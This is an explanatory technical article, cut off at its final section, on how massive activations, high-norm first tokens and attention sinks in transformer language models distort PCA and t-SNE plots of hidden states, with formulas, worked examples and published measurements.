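# How first-token outliers, attention sinks and massive activations distort plots of language model activations

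## Hidden states and the plots made from them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It does this by computing a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each word or word fragment and updating that vector at each layer. Researchers study these vectors to find out what a model represents and at which layer. The vectors have too many dimensions to plot directly, so a common first step is to project them onto two dimensions and see which lie close together.

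A few of the vectors can distort such a plot. In many models the vector for the first token of a text, and sometimes the vector for an early punctuation mark, is many times longer than the others. Researchers use "massive activations" for the extreme numbers inside these vectors and "attention sinks" for tokens that draw a large share of the model's attention. One such vector can stretch an axis so far that all the other points are squeezed together, and the plot may then show a gap between early and later text that comes almost entirely from a single token.

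### From text to hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and numbers their positions from zero. Position 0 holds the first real token, which in some models is a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. In an example from *the curious case of the bos token*, a LessWrong post, the text "Good morning" becomes a BOS token, then "Good", then "morning" with its leading space. TransformerLens, a software library for extracting activations, puts a BOS token in front of most texts by default. *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* says this gives better results even in models trained without one, because parts of the model often use the first position as a resting place and lose information about the word there. Two people who plot the same model with different software may have different tokens at position 0.

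The models in question are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT-2 and Llama. Such a model looks up a starting vector for each token, its embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers, also called blocks. Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens; the feed-forward part, or MLP, works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, in the scheme of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

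h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention output(ℓ) + feed-forward output(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. There is one stream per token, and its value after a given layer is the token's hidden state, or activation vector, at that layer. Terminology varies between papers, but the "hidden states" that the Hugging Face transformers library returns are residual stream vectors, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

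Because layers keep adding, hidden states tend to grow. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, fed random tokens to a GPT-2 with 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. The average hidden state was about 11 times longer after the first layer than at the embedding, and about 110 times longer after the last. (The length, or norm, of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.)

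Attention is the only step at which information passes between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector, called the query, key and value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and the tokens to its left, because a causal mask excludes later tokens. It then turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of the values. The token at position 0 has nothing to its left, so all its attention goes to itself, and its hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens. If every text starts with the same BOS token, position 0 therefore has the same hidden state in every text at a given layer.

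One more component matters for what follows. In most current models a normalisation step precedes the attention part and another precedes the feed-forward part. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula,

LN(h) = γ ⊙ (h − μ)/σ + β,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of that one vector, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Multiply h by 100 and μ and σ grow by 100 as well, so the result stays the same. The next block receives practically the same input from a very long hidden state as from a short one pointing the same way. A plot of the residual stream has no such step in front of it. It takes the vectors at full length, and can therefore show enormous differences that the next block never receives as differences of size.

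### From hidden states to a matrix, and from the matrix to a plot

To make a plot, researchers first choose which texts to run, which layers to record and which tokens to keep. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran passages from a collection of old books through two models, using 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMa-7B. In every block they recorded six vectors per token, two from the residual stream (one after each addition) and four from the outputs of the attention, feed-forward and normalisation steps. This gave 131,072 vectors at each recording point for each model. Stacked together, these vectors form a matrix X with n rows, one per token, and d columns, one per coordinate.

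Other studies keep the hidden state of only one token per text. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adds the vector for a concept at one of ten positions in a prompt and records the hidden state of the prompt's final token. With 100 concepts, and after averaging over 30 repetitions, each layer yields 1,000 points, plus one for the run without an added vector. Keeping only the final token automatically excludes position 0, whereas a matrix of all tokens includes it once per text.

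The most common way to reduce d dimensions to two is principal component analysis, or PCA. It finds the direction in which the points spread most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. *PCA-Plus* illustrates this with a cigar-shaped cloud of points, where the first axis runs along the cigar's length.

Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the method from the covariance matrix. Write xᵢ for row i of the matrix and m for the mean of all rows. The covariance matrix is

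S = (1/(n − 1)) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ,

and the variance of the data along a direction a of length one is aᵀSa. Maximising this quantity under the condition aᵀa = 1 leads to the equation Sa = λa. The solutions are the eigenvectors of S, and each eigenvalue λ equals the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component, PC1. Dividing λ₁ by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the PC1 share, the fraction of total variance that lies along that one axis.

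For example, the points (7, 4), (6, 5), (3, 2) and (4, 1) have mean (5, 3).

| Point | Minus the mean | Coordinate on PC1 | Coordinate on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 4) | (2, 1) | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| (6, 5) | (1, 2) | 2.12 | −0.71 |
| (3, 2) | (−2, −1) | −2.12 | −0.71 |
| (4, 1) | (−1, −2) | −2.12 | 0.71 |

The covariance matrix has 10/3 in both diagonal entries and 8/3 in the other two. Its eigenvalues are 6 and 2/3. PC1 runs along the diagonal (1, 1) and PC2 along (1, −1). PC1 accounts for 6 divided by 20/3, or 90 percent, of the variance. Keeping only PC1 would lose the other 10 percent and make two pairs of points coincide. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so a cluster may appear on the left of one plot and on the right of another even when the data are the same.

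Subtracting the mean (the second column of the table) is called centring. Without it, the method measures spread around the origin, and the first direction tends to point towards the mean of the points. For the four points, the leading direction without centring is about 32 degrees from the horizontal axis instead of 45, close to the 31-degree line from the origin to the mean, and it accounts for 98 percent of the total spread instead of 90. The higher percentage doesn't mean that this direction captures more of the differences between the points. Jolliffe and Cadima treat centring as standard but add that the centred and uncentred versions often have many similar eigenvectors. Both versions are used on language models. Ning and colleagues deliberately skip centring to keep the origin in place, so percentages from plots like theirs are not directly comparable with those from centred plots.

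PCA is linear, so every axis of the plot is a fixed direction in the original space. t-SNE and UMAP drop this property to keep neighbours together. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities pᵢⱼ that i and j are neighbours, does the same for a trial layout in the plane to get qᵢⱼ, and shifts the layout to reduce Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). This sum grows sharply when close neighbours are placed far apart but hardly at all when distant points are placed at the wrong distance, so the gaps between groups in a t-SNE plot carry little information. A setting called perplexity, usually between 5 and 50, controls roughly how many neighbours count. UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then searches for a two-dimensional layout that preserves the graph. The user sets the number of neighbours and the minimum spacing of points, and different runs can give different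 plots.

Both methods need a definition of distance. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line length ‖x − y‖. Cosine distance is

1 − (x · y)/(‖x‖ ‖y‖),

which depends only on the angle between the vectors and runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0) and (100, 0) are 99 apart by the first measure and 0 apart by the second. For (1, 0) and (0, 1) the figures are 1.41 and 1. In a set of hidden states with very unequal lengths, the two definitions can pick out entirely different neighbours.

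The choice of distance can change what a plot seems to show, even in a small, well-behaved dataset. Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate PCA with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. Two components hold over 95 percent of the variance, and a compact group in the plot is thought to be one species. *Beyond Explained Variance* (Marchetti, 2026) applied t-SNE to the same teeth and got a ring with no clusters using cosine distance, but no ring using Euclidean distance. Marchetti takes the ring to be the true shape. That conclusion needs some caution, because cosine distance may itself have produced the ring. It ignores length, so centred points that lie near a plane differ almost only in angle, and angles lie on a circle. The example better supports the weaker claim that neither a high share of explained variance nor a switch to another distance guarantees that the groups in a plot are real.

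### What researchers read off the plots

Researchers mostly look for clusters in these plots. In the introspection experiment, the points for the ten positions largely overlap below a certain layer and form ten separate clusters at that layer, so the study places a change in the model's processing there. Ning and colleagues found that, in both of their models, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs occupy different regions of the plot across many layers.

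Curves are the other familiar shape in these plots. Song and Zhong split each hidden state into an overall mean, an average effect of its position, an average effect of its text, and a remainder. In PCA plots, the position effects often form a smooth spiral, while the text effects cluster by topic. The spiral is partly explained in GPT-2 by the learned position vectors that the model adds to the embeddings, which already form a helix. Llama has no such vectors and instead encodes position by rotating queries and keys inside the attention heads. Ning and colleagues could not tell from their plots whether the pattern they saw across positions came from this rotation or from the growing amount of preceding text.

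A series of plots, one per layer, can also show how a representation develops. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares several points in the residual stream in this way and picks out, by eye, the one after attention in layer 11 as the best at separating two classes of input. *Representations in Motion* (2026) prints a PCA plot for each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only as illustrations, and computes all its measurements in the full space. A misleading projection would do less harm there than in a study that bases its findings on the plots.

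PCA has a weakness that bears on all of these readings. The total variance it divides among its axes is

(1/(n − 1)) Σ ‖xᵢ − m‖²,

a sum of squared distances from the mean. A point ten times as far out as another counts a hundred times as much. Jolliffe and Cadima call the method sensitive to outliers "by its very nature", and language models supply outliers of unusual size: *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports activations at the affected token hundreds or even thousands of times greater than at other tokens. Position 0 accounts for only one row in 1,024 of Ning and colleagues' GPT-2 data and one in 2,048 of their LLaMa data. They still left it out of many of their plots, so that it would not hide the detail in all the other rows, and Song and Zhong removed the first token too, because it "usually distorts visualization significantly".

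## What massive activations and attention sinks are, and how they differ

The first token, which Ning and colleagues left out of many of their plots, usually has massive activations and is also an attention sink. These are different phenomena, though papers sometimes treat them as one because they often occur together. Researchers measure massive activations in a model's hidden states and attention sinks in its attention weights, and a model can have one with little of the other.

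The difference matters for plots because only massive activations appear in the matrix of hidden states. An attention sink can have a hidden-state vector of ordinary length, and such a vector does not distort PCA.

### Massive activations and high-norm tokens

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual criterion. An activation here is one coordinate of one token's hidden state. It is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. The paper's best-known values come from models released in 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest, though newer models show the same pattern with different values.

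| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5; 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 |

For LLaMA2-7B these are the largest of about 40,000 numbers, and Sun, Chen and colleagues count four of them as massive. The value 157 is above 100 but only about 785 times the median, so whether it qualifies depends on how one reads "around" in the definition, which they themselves call loose. The cutoff is clear in LLaMA2-13B, where the next largest value after 781 is 51.

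A massive activation is a single number, but it can greatly lengthen the whole vector, which is what a plot shows. In LLaMA2-13B, both massive activations are in the first token's hidden state, which has 5,120 coordinates. These two values alone give it a length of √(1,264² + 781²), or about 1,486. If every coordinate had the median magnitude of 0.4, the length would be about 29. Two massive activations are therefore enough to make a high-norm token, meaning one whose hidden state is many times longer than those of other tokens.

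In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) study whole hidden-state vectors with large norms instead of single large activations. They found that within one model, these vectors all point in practically the same direction, even when they come from different texts, positions and layers. They ran 1,000 rows of Wikipedia text through LLaMA2-7B, collected every hidden state with a norm above 500 from all layers, and measured an average angle of 3.1 degrees between them. In seven other models, the average ranged from 1.0 degree (Qwen2.5-1.5B) to 8.0 degrees (Pythia-160M). They chose the norm cut-off for each model by eye, but this hardly weakens the result, because two random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles.

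The older LLaMA2-7B figures fit this. The model's four massive activations belong to two tokens, with two coordinates each. The value 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547, and 802 is 1.68 times 477. We would expect nearly equal ratios like these if the two tokens held the same vector at different lengths.

The threshold of 100 does not carry over to small models, which show the same pattern at lower values. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, therefore take the layer where the ratio of largest to median coordinate peaks at the sink token, and pick the largest coordinate there. This rule always selects a coordinate, even when none stands out, so they also sort the coordinates by size and compute the largest ratio between neighbours, which they call isolation. In Pythia-410m, isolation starts near 1 and reaches about 17 by the end of training.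 In their own models, trained for much less time, it stayed low, and no large gap separated the largest coordinate from the rest.

They also found that chance in training determines which coordinates are large. Three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed have none of their top three coordinates in common. A published list of coordinate numbers, such as 1415 and 2533 for LLaMA2-7B, should therefore not be reused for a separately trained model, even one with the same design.

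### Which tokens carry them

In every model that Sun, Chen and colleagues examined, massive activations occupied very few, fixed coordinates. The tokens varied more, and they sorted the models into three classes:

- First token only: LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2.
- First token plus the first full stop or newline: LLaMA2-7B and its chat version.
- First token, punctuation and newlines, and some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of": LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2.

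When Mixtral was given texts of 4,096 tokens, massive activations on punctuation marks and words with little meaning occurred mostly near the beginning. This is a problem for plots coloured by position, which will show these tokens as early tokens.

The first token in this scheme can be a BOS token or an ordinary word, and some models behave very differently in the two cases. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) ran short examples without a BOS token, then with one at the start, in the middle and at the end. The table shows where massive activations appeared.

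| Model | Ordinary word at position 0 | BOS token at position 0 | BOS token later in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, Phi-3 | yes | yes | no |
| Llama-3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | no | yes | yes |
| Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | no | yes | yes |
| Gemma-2, 27B | no | yes | no |

Mistral-7B is the clearest exception to the three classes. Without a BOS token, its massive activations appear at the first full stop, not the first word. Adding a BOS token at position 0 moves them from the full stop to the BOS token. Wang and colleagues also found no long vectors among Mistral's opening words. They suspected the cause was its sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend to only a limited stretch of preceding text. The BOS test counts against that explanation, because the window is the same with and without a BOS token, and a short sentence fits inside it.

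The evidence that almost any token can develop massive activations in first position is much stronger for Llama and Qwen models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) placed every vocabulary item at position 0 in seven of these models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of the items developed massive activations there, including 31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B, but they rarely did so at later positions. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

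### Outlier dimensions

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large for many or all tokens, which makes it a column of large numbers in the matrix of hidden states. A massive activation is a single very large entry in that matrix, and the rest of its column may be ordinary. An outlier dimension that varies across tokens can stretch the whole cloud of points in a plot, but if its value is nearly the same for every token, centring removes most of its effect. Massive activations place a few points far from the rest.

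Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether massive activations occur in the same coordinates as outlier features, which they identified using a criterion from Dettmers and colleagues. A coordinate qualifies if its magnitude exceeds 6.0 in more than 25 percent of layers and for more than 6 percent of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 such coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them held massive activations.

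Part of this result follows from the definitions. Six percent of a 4,096-token text is about 246 tokens, so a coordinate cannot qualify by being extreme at only one or two. But the test also shows that the coordinates with massive activations are unremarkable at nearly all other tokens. This may not hold for every model. In Gemma-2-27B, the two kinds of outlier appear together. According to Oh and colleagues, that model has large values in certain coordinates across all tokens, and a BOS token at the start adds a value more than ten times larger than those of the other tokens.

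The terms are also easy to confuse in the literature on quantization, which means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. There, "outlier channels" usually means large coordinates in the inputs to a layer's weight matrices. Wang and colleagues point out that most of these inputs have already been normalised, so the vectors are no longer unusually long even when they have outlier channels. Outliers reported in a quantization paper may therefore imply nothing about the lengths of the model's hidden states.

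### Attention sinks

The definition of an attention sink makes no reference to the hidden state and concerns only the attention weights. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use a score that they take from Gu and colleagues. For a text of T tokens, the sink score of position k in one head is

α(k) = (1/T) Σₜ A(t, k),

where A(t, k) is the weight that the token at position t gives to the token at position k. The head has an attention sink if some position in the first half of the text scores above a threshold, which they set at 0.3 for texts of 64 tokens. The sink ratio is the fraction of all heads in the model that have one.

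If every token spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first token would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/64)/64, or about 0.07, because all the others can attend to it. The threshold of 0.3 is about four times that. Later positions are at a disadvantage because fewer tokens can attend to them. Only 33 of the 64 tokens can attend to the 32nd, for example, so its score cannot exceed 0.52 however much attention each of them gives it.

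A sink score is therefore specific to a position in a particular head, and the same token may be a sink in one head and not in another. Massive activations occur in the residual stream, which all heads in a layer read from.

Sun, Chen and colleagues examined the raw attention scores, which the model exponentiates and then normalises to get the attention weights. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2. From layer 3 on, the raw scores for most tokens tend to be negative, while those for the two tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Because the scores are exponentiated, a modest gap between them produces a large gap in the weights. If the first token has a score of 1 and fifty others have −4 each, the first token receives about 75 percent of the weight.

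Xiao and colleagues described heavy attention to the starting token. Sun, Chen and colleagues later found that in LLaMA2-7B and Phi-2, other tokens with massive activations also attract heavy attention. This is the main evidence that massive activations and attention sinks are related beyond both tending to occur at the start of a text.

### How the two arise together

The vector at position 0 starts at an ordinary size. In LLaMA2-7B, Wang and colleagues found that its average length rose from 3.49 just before the feed-forward part of layer 2 to 932 just after it.

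Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the jump by the structure of the feed-forward part in Llama-type models. It applies two matrices to its input, passes one of the results through a smooth gating function, multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate, and applies a third matrix. For the tokens in question the gating function changes almost nothing, so the output is approximately quadratic in the input. For a few output coordinates k it comes close to

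λₖ (s · x)²,

where x is the normalised input, s is a fixed direction of length one and λₖ is a very large number. With d coordinates, x has length √d (leaving aside learned scale factors), so the expression equals λₖ d cos²θ, where θ is the angle between x and s. An input whose cosine with s is 0.5 produces an output 100 times as large as one whose cosine is 0.05.

Few coordinates have a large λₖ, which explains why few become massive. Those coordinates share nearly the same s, so they grow together and in fixed proportions. Most token vectors are almost at right angles to s, so they don't trigger this growth.

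The first token lines up with s because of its position. It attends only to itself, so the attention part multiplies its normalised vector by the same matrix in every text, and that matrix turns most vectors towards s. Measurements by Wang and colleagues agree with this. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 2, tokens at position 0 have a component of about 1.5 along the triggering direction, and the same tokens at position 1 mostly have a much smaller one.

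Researchers agree less about whether attention contributes to the high norms of full stops and newlines. Wang and colleagues removed all the attention parts from LLaMA2-7B and ran each vocabulary item through it separately. The five output vectors with the largest norms included those for the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the newline and the BOS token. They conclude that attention plays an insignificant role for high-norm tokens after the first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues hold that attention does play a role, because in early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves, which puts them in much the same situation as a first token.

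The experiment shows that a full stop's activation vector can become long without any attention, but attention must still help determine whether it does so in a real text. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or newline has massive activations. A second full stop starts from the same embedding, so only attention could make the two differ. Mistral's full stop loses its massive activations when a BOS token precedes it, which is further evidence that attention plays a role.

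*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives a similar account of the jump but attributes more of it to normalisation. In Qwen3-4B, the jump happens at layer 7. The normalisation step before the feed-forward part multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and in that layer the largest factors fall on coordinates where the first token already has large values. Removing only the normalisation step made the massive activations much smaller, but they still appeared and persisted. When only the feed-forward part was removed, they appeared in the middle of the network and then faded. So the feed-forward part is the main source of massive activations, and normalisation affects their size.

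Most of the models in these studies have one or two such layers, always early, but the reported positions do not always match. Oh and colleagues put the jump at layer 2 in Llama-3-8B and its instruction-tuned version. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives layers 6 and 7 for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version. Plotting the token lengths layer by layer is a better way to find the layer for a particular model than looking it up.

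After the jump, the residual stream carries the large values forward. Later layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected coordinates, so the values hardly change until a layer near the end adds nearly equal values of opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations last from layer 2 to layer 30, and layer 31 cancels most of them. In Qwen3-4B, however, the first token has massive activations again in the final two layers. In Gemma-2, the values rise gradually and then fall, with no long plateau.

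Normalisation then gives the next layer practically the same vector for every high-norm token. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of coordinates, without first subtracting the mean. Suppose a vector of 4,096 coordinates has the values 2,000 and 1,200 in two places and 1 or −1 everywhere else. Its length is about 2,333. After RMSNorm, the two large coordinates are about 55 and 33, and the others are about 0.027 in size. RMSNorm would leave an ordinary vector of only 1s and −1s unchanged, so whatever the small coordinates encode about the token is about 36 times weaker in the high-norm vector.

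A head computes its keys from these normalised vectors, so the keys of high-norm tokens are nearly the same in every text. Whether the head has a sink depends on whether its queries generally point more towards that fixed key than towards the keys of other tokens. The stronger evidence for this comes from training experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. When they raised the number of dimensions per head from 8 to 128, which leaves more room to keep the sink's key apart from the others, the sink ratio rose from 4.1 to 46 percent. They also show t-SNE plots in which the queries lie closer to the sink keys in a head with a sink than in a head without one, but these are weak evidence on their own because distances between groups in a t-SNE plot mean little.

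### A constant that the model needs

If the vector is nearly the same in every text, it cannot carry much information about the text. To test what it does, Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote only the massive activations in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They then measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts text well, and accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

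| Model and change | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

In LLaMA2-7B the edit changes at most four numbers. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero had no effect on performance, so the damage depends on which activations are zeroed. Replacing the massive activations with their means from 100 other texts worked as well as keeping the original values. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141 across texts, and in LLaMA2-13B the variation is only about 1 percent. The model's performance depends on these large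 values being present, but the small differences between texts seem to have no use.

Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as bias terms, meaning constants that a network adds regardless of its input. This is probably the most important result about massive activations for interpreting plots, because when a high-norm token dominates an axis, the axis mostly shows that a constant is present.

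Oh and colleagues found the same dependence in the weights that produce the values. In Llama-3-8B, they zeroed the five rows in each of two feed-forward matrices that produce the five largest intermediate values. These rows hold about 0.0005 percent of all parameters, but average perplexity rose from 8.2 to 123. When they kept only those rows and zeroed the rest of both matrices, it rose to just 21. Llama-3.1-405B behaved similarly. Its perplexity was 3.6 when intact, 1,135 with those rows zeroed and 5.8 with only those rows kept in the two matrices.

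A plot can still leave out the high-norm tokens. Removing their rows from a matrix of recorded activations changes only the analysis, unlike deleting a number inside a running model, which changes the computation that follows.

### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues roughly that massive activations cause attention sinks. It describes sinks as a downstream consequence of the first token's collapse onto one direction. There is good evidence for this in some trained models. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) held the three largest coordinates of Llama-3-8B at zero or at an ordinary value throughout the network, and the average attention to the BOS token fell from 0.675 to 0.049. Attention to the current and preceding tokens barely changed, and the freed weight spread over the rest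 of the text.

The same edit did not remove the sink in two older models. Attention to the BOS token went from 0.547 to 0.550 in GPT-2 and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410m. Prediction got much worse in all three models, so the edit did affect them. Li used only eight texts. The edit also changed only three coordinates, so smaller coordinates may have kept the sink in place in GPT-2 and Pythia.

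Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each, and varied the normalisation. This avoided the problem of damaging a finished model.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each block (the usual design) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
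| After each block, and before it only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

A second normalisation step limits how much any block can add to the residual stream, and the largest activation falls to between a seventh and a fortieth of its usual size. The sinks remain, and the models predict text as well as before or slightly better. The values 520 and 153 still exceed the 2024 criterion's threshold of 100, so it is safer to call massive activations "suppressed" in these models than "absent". Still, with DynamicTanh the sink ratio rises while the largest value falls by 96 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sinks need massive activations. McClendon and colleagues mention another case from earlier work, in which changing how gradients flow during training suppressed massive activations but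 left the sinks in place.

Sinks can also become weaker while massive activations remain. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues counted only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 in the training loss, the sink ratio dropped to 13 percent and the largest activation grew to 38,470. They infer that sinks mainly help with prediction from short contexts. The size of the drop is somewhat doubtful, because they measured all sink ratios on texts of 64 tokens, and these models were never trained to predict at such early positions. Other changes, such as gates that depend on the current hidden state, nearly eliminate both sinks and massive activations.

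The two sets of results are compatible. In a trained Llama model, the sink depends on the massive activations, and removing them removes the sink. A model trained with a design that discourages massive activations forms its sinks in some other way. Massive activations therefore cause sinks in some models but not in all. A high sink score does not prove that the token's vector is long, so checking that requires measuring the length.

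### Hybrid models

Most of this research is on models in which every layer uses full attention. Several recent open models, including Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, combine full attention with linear attention. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size running summary of earlier tokens instead of comparing each token with all of them. This takes less compute on long texts but is worse for recalling details, so these hybrid models include a full-attention layer at intervals.

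Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that the long plateau breaks up in hybrid linear attention models. They studied five kinds of linear attention in 24-layer models. When the models had only two full-attention layers, the activations at the sink token peaked just before a full-attention layer in at least 99.4 percent of cases, over 500 texts. They also tracked a single coordinate in one model. Layer 11 added a large value to it, the token acted as a sink during the full attention of layer 12, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the value.

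The more full-attention layers a model has, the less the activation drops between these peaks. In 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet models, the activation between two peaks averaged 18 percent of the lower peak with two full-attention layers, 27 percent with four and 78 percent with eight. When every layer uses full attention, the activation forms the familiar plateau. Twelve public models, with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, showed the same arrangement of peaks and plateaus, though the heights varied widely.

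This undermines a common way of finding massive activations, which is to take the largest value in each layer and assume it always belongs to the same token. In the hybrids, the token with the largest value changes more often between layers, and the sink token ranks lower and less consistently. A curve of the largest value per layer may therefore mix values from different tokens. Su and colleagues instead pick the token that receives the most attention, averaged over the full-attention layers and adjusted for how many later tokens can attend to it, and then follow its largest coordinate through the network. They use attention only to choose the token; whether it has a massive activation at a given layer still depends on the values in its hidden state.

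Removing the peaks also hurts these models' accuracy. When Su and colleagues deleted the first token's four largest coordinates before every full-attention layer in six Gated DeltaNet hybrids, mean accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 percent. Deleting four random coordinates, which they tried in two of the models, left results close to normal. The first token can be just as extreme in a hybrid as in an older model, but it may be extreme at one layer and not at the next. In plots with one panel per layer, an outlier could appear just before a full-attention layer and vanish right after it, with no comparable change in the other tokens.

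## How a few long vectors take over the first principal component

A single high-norm token can determine the direction of the first principal component, even in a matrix with thousands of rows, because PCA weights each row by its squared distance from the mean. A short calculation gives the share of variance due to such tokens. This share depends not only on the model but also on the length of the texts and which tokens the researcher keeps.

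### The formula for centred PCA

We can divide the rows into two groups. A fraction f are high-norm tokens with nearly identical vectors. They lie at a distance D from the mean of the content tokens, in the direction of a unit vector u. The rest are content tokens, with covariance matrix C and total variance V, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

Centring subtracts the mean of all rows, which lies a distance fD from the content mean along u. The high-norm tokens are then at (1 − f)D on that line, and the middle of the content tokens is at −fD. The variance between the two groups is

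f · (1 − f)²D² + (1 − f) · f²D² = f(1 − f)D²,

so the full covariance matrix is

S = f(1 − f)D² uuᵀ + (1 − f)C.

The first term adds variance along one direction only. If that direction becomes PC1, then

PC1 share ≈ f(1 − f)D² / [f(1 − f)D² + (1 − f)V] = fD² / (fD² + V).

The formula assumes that the extreme vectors are nearly identical, and the small angles Wang and colleagues measured between them support this. Even in Pythia-160M, where the angles were largest, only about 1 percent of the vectors' squared length falls outside their common direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found a similarly consistent direction in Qwen3-4B, along with a stable length across the middle layers. Differences in length matter little, because the vectors still lie along nearly the same line.

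The formula also assumes that no direction among the content tokens has a variance comparable to fD². If λ is the largest variance of the content tokens along any direction, the PC1 share lies between fD²/(fD² + V) and (fD² + λ)/(fD² + V), so the formula slightly underestimates the share when λ is small. When λ is larger than fD², PC1 may describe the content tokens instead.

### The effect of text length

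Suppose every text has T tokens, exactly one of which is high-norm. Then f = 1/T, and the share is D²/(D² + TV). If we set V = 1, the unit of length is the typical distance of a content token from the mean. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that a few tokens, always including the first, have norms ten to a hundred times larger than any other token's, so the table covers that range.

| Distance D | 128 tokens | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
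|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 16% | 5% |
| 30 | 88% | 64% | 31% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 83% |

With D = 30, the share in a 128-token text is 900/(900 + 128), or about 88%. It falls to one half at 900 tokens. Adding more texts of the same length does not lower the share, because each text also adds a first token, so f stays at 1/T.

PC1 can point at the high-norm tokens even when its share of the variance is low. Suppose the content tokens' strongest direction holds 4 percent of their variance and is at right angles to u. With D = 30, the high-norm tokens determine PC1 as long as 900/T is above 0.04, which is up to 22,500 tokens per text. Over that range, PC1's share falls to about 4 percent, from 31 percent at 2,048 tokens.

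Ratios of norms are only a rough guide to D, because norms are measured from the origin, while D and V are measured from the mean of the content tokens. If content tokens have length 1 but share a common component of length 0.8, their variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. A token 30 times as long, at right angles to this component, is then 50 typical distances from the mean. In 512-token texts, it accounts for 83 percent of the variance, compared with the 64 percent that the norm ratio of 30 would give.

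### Measured shares

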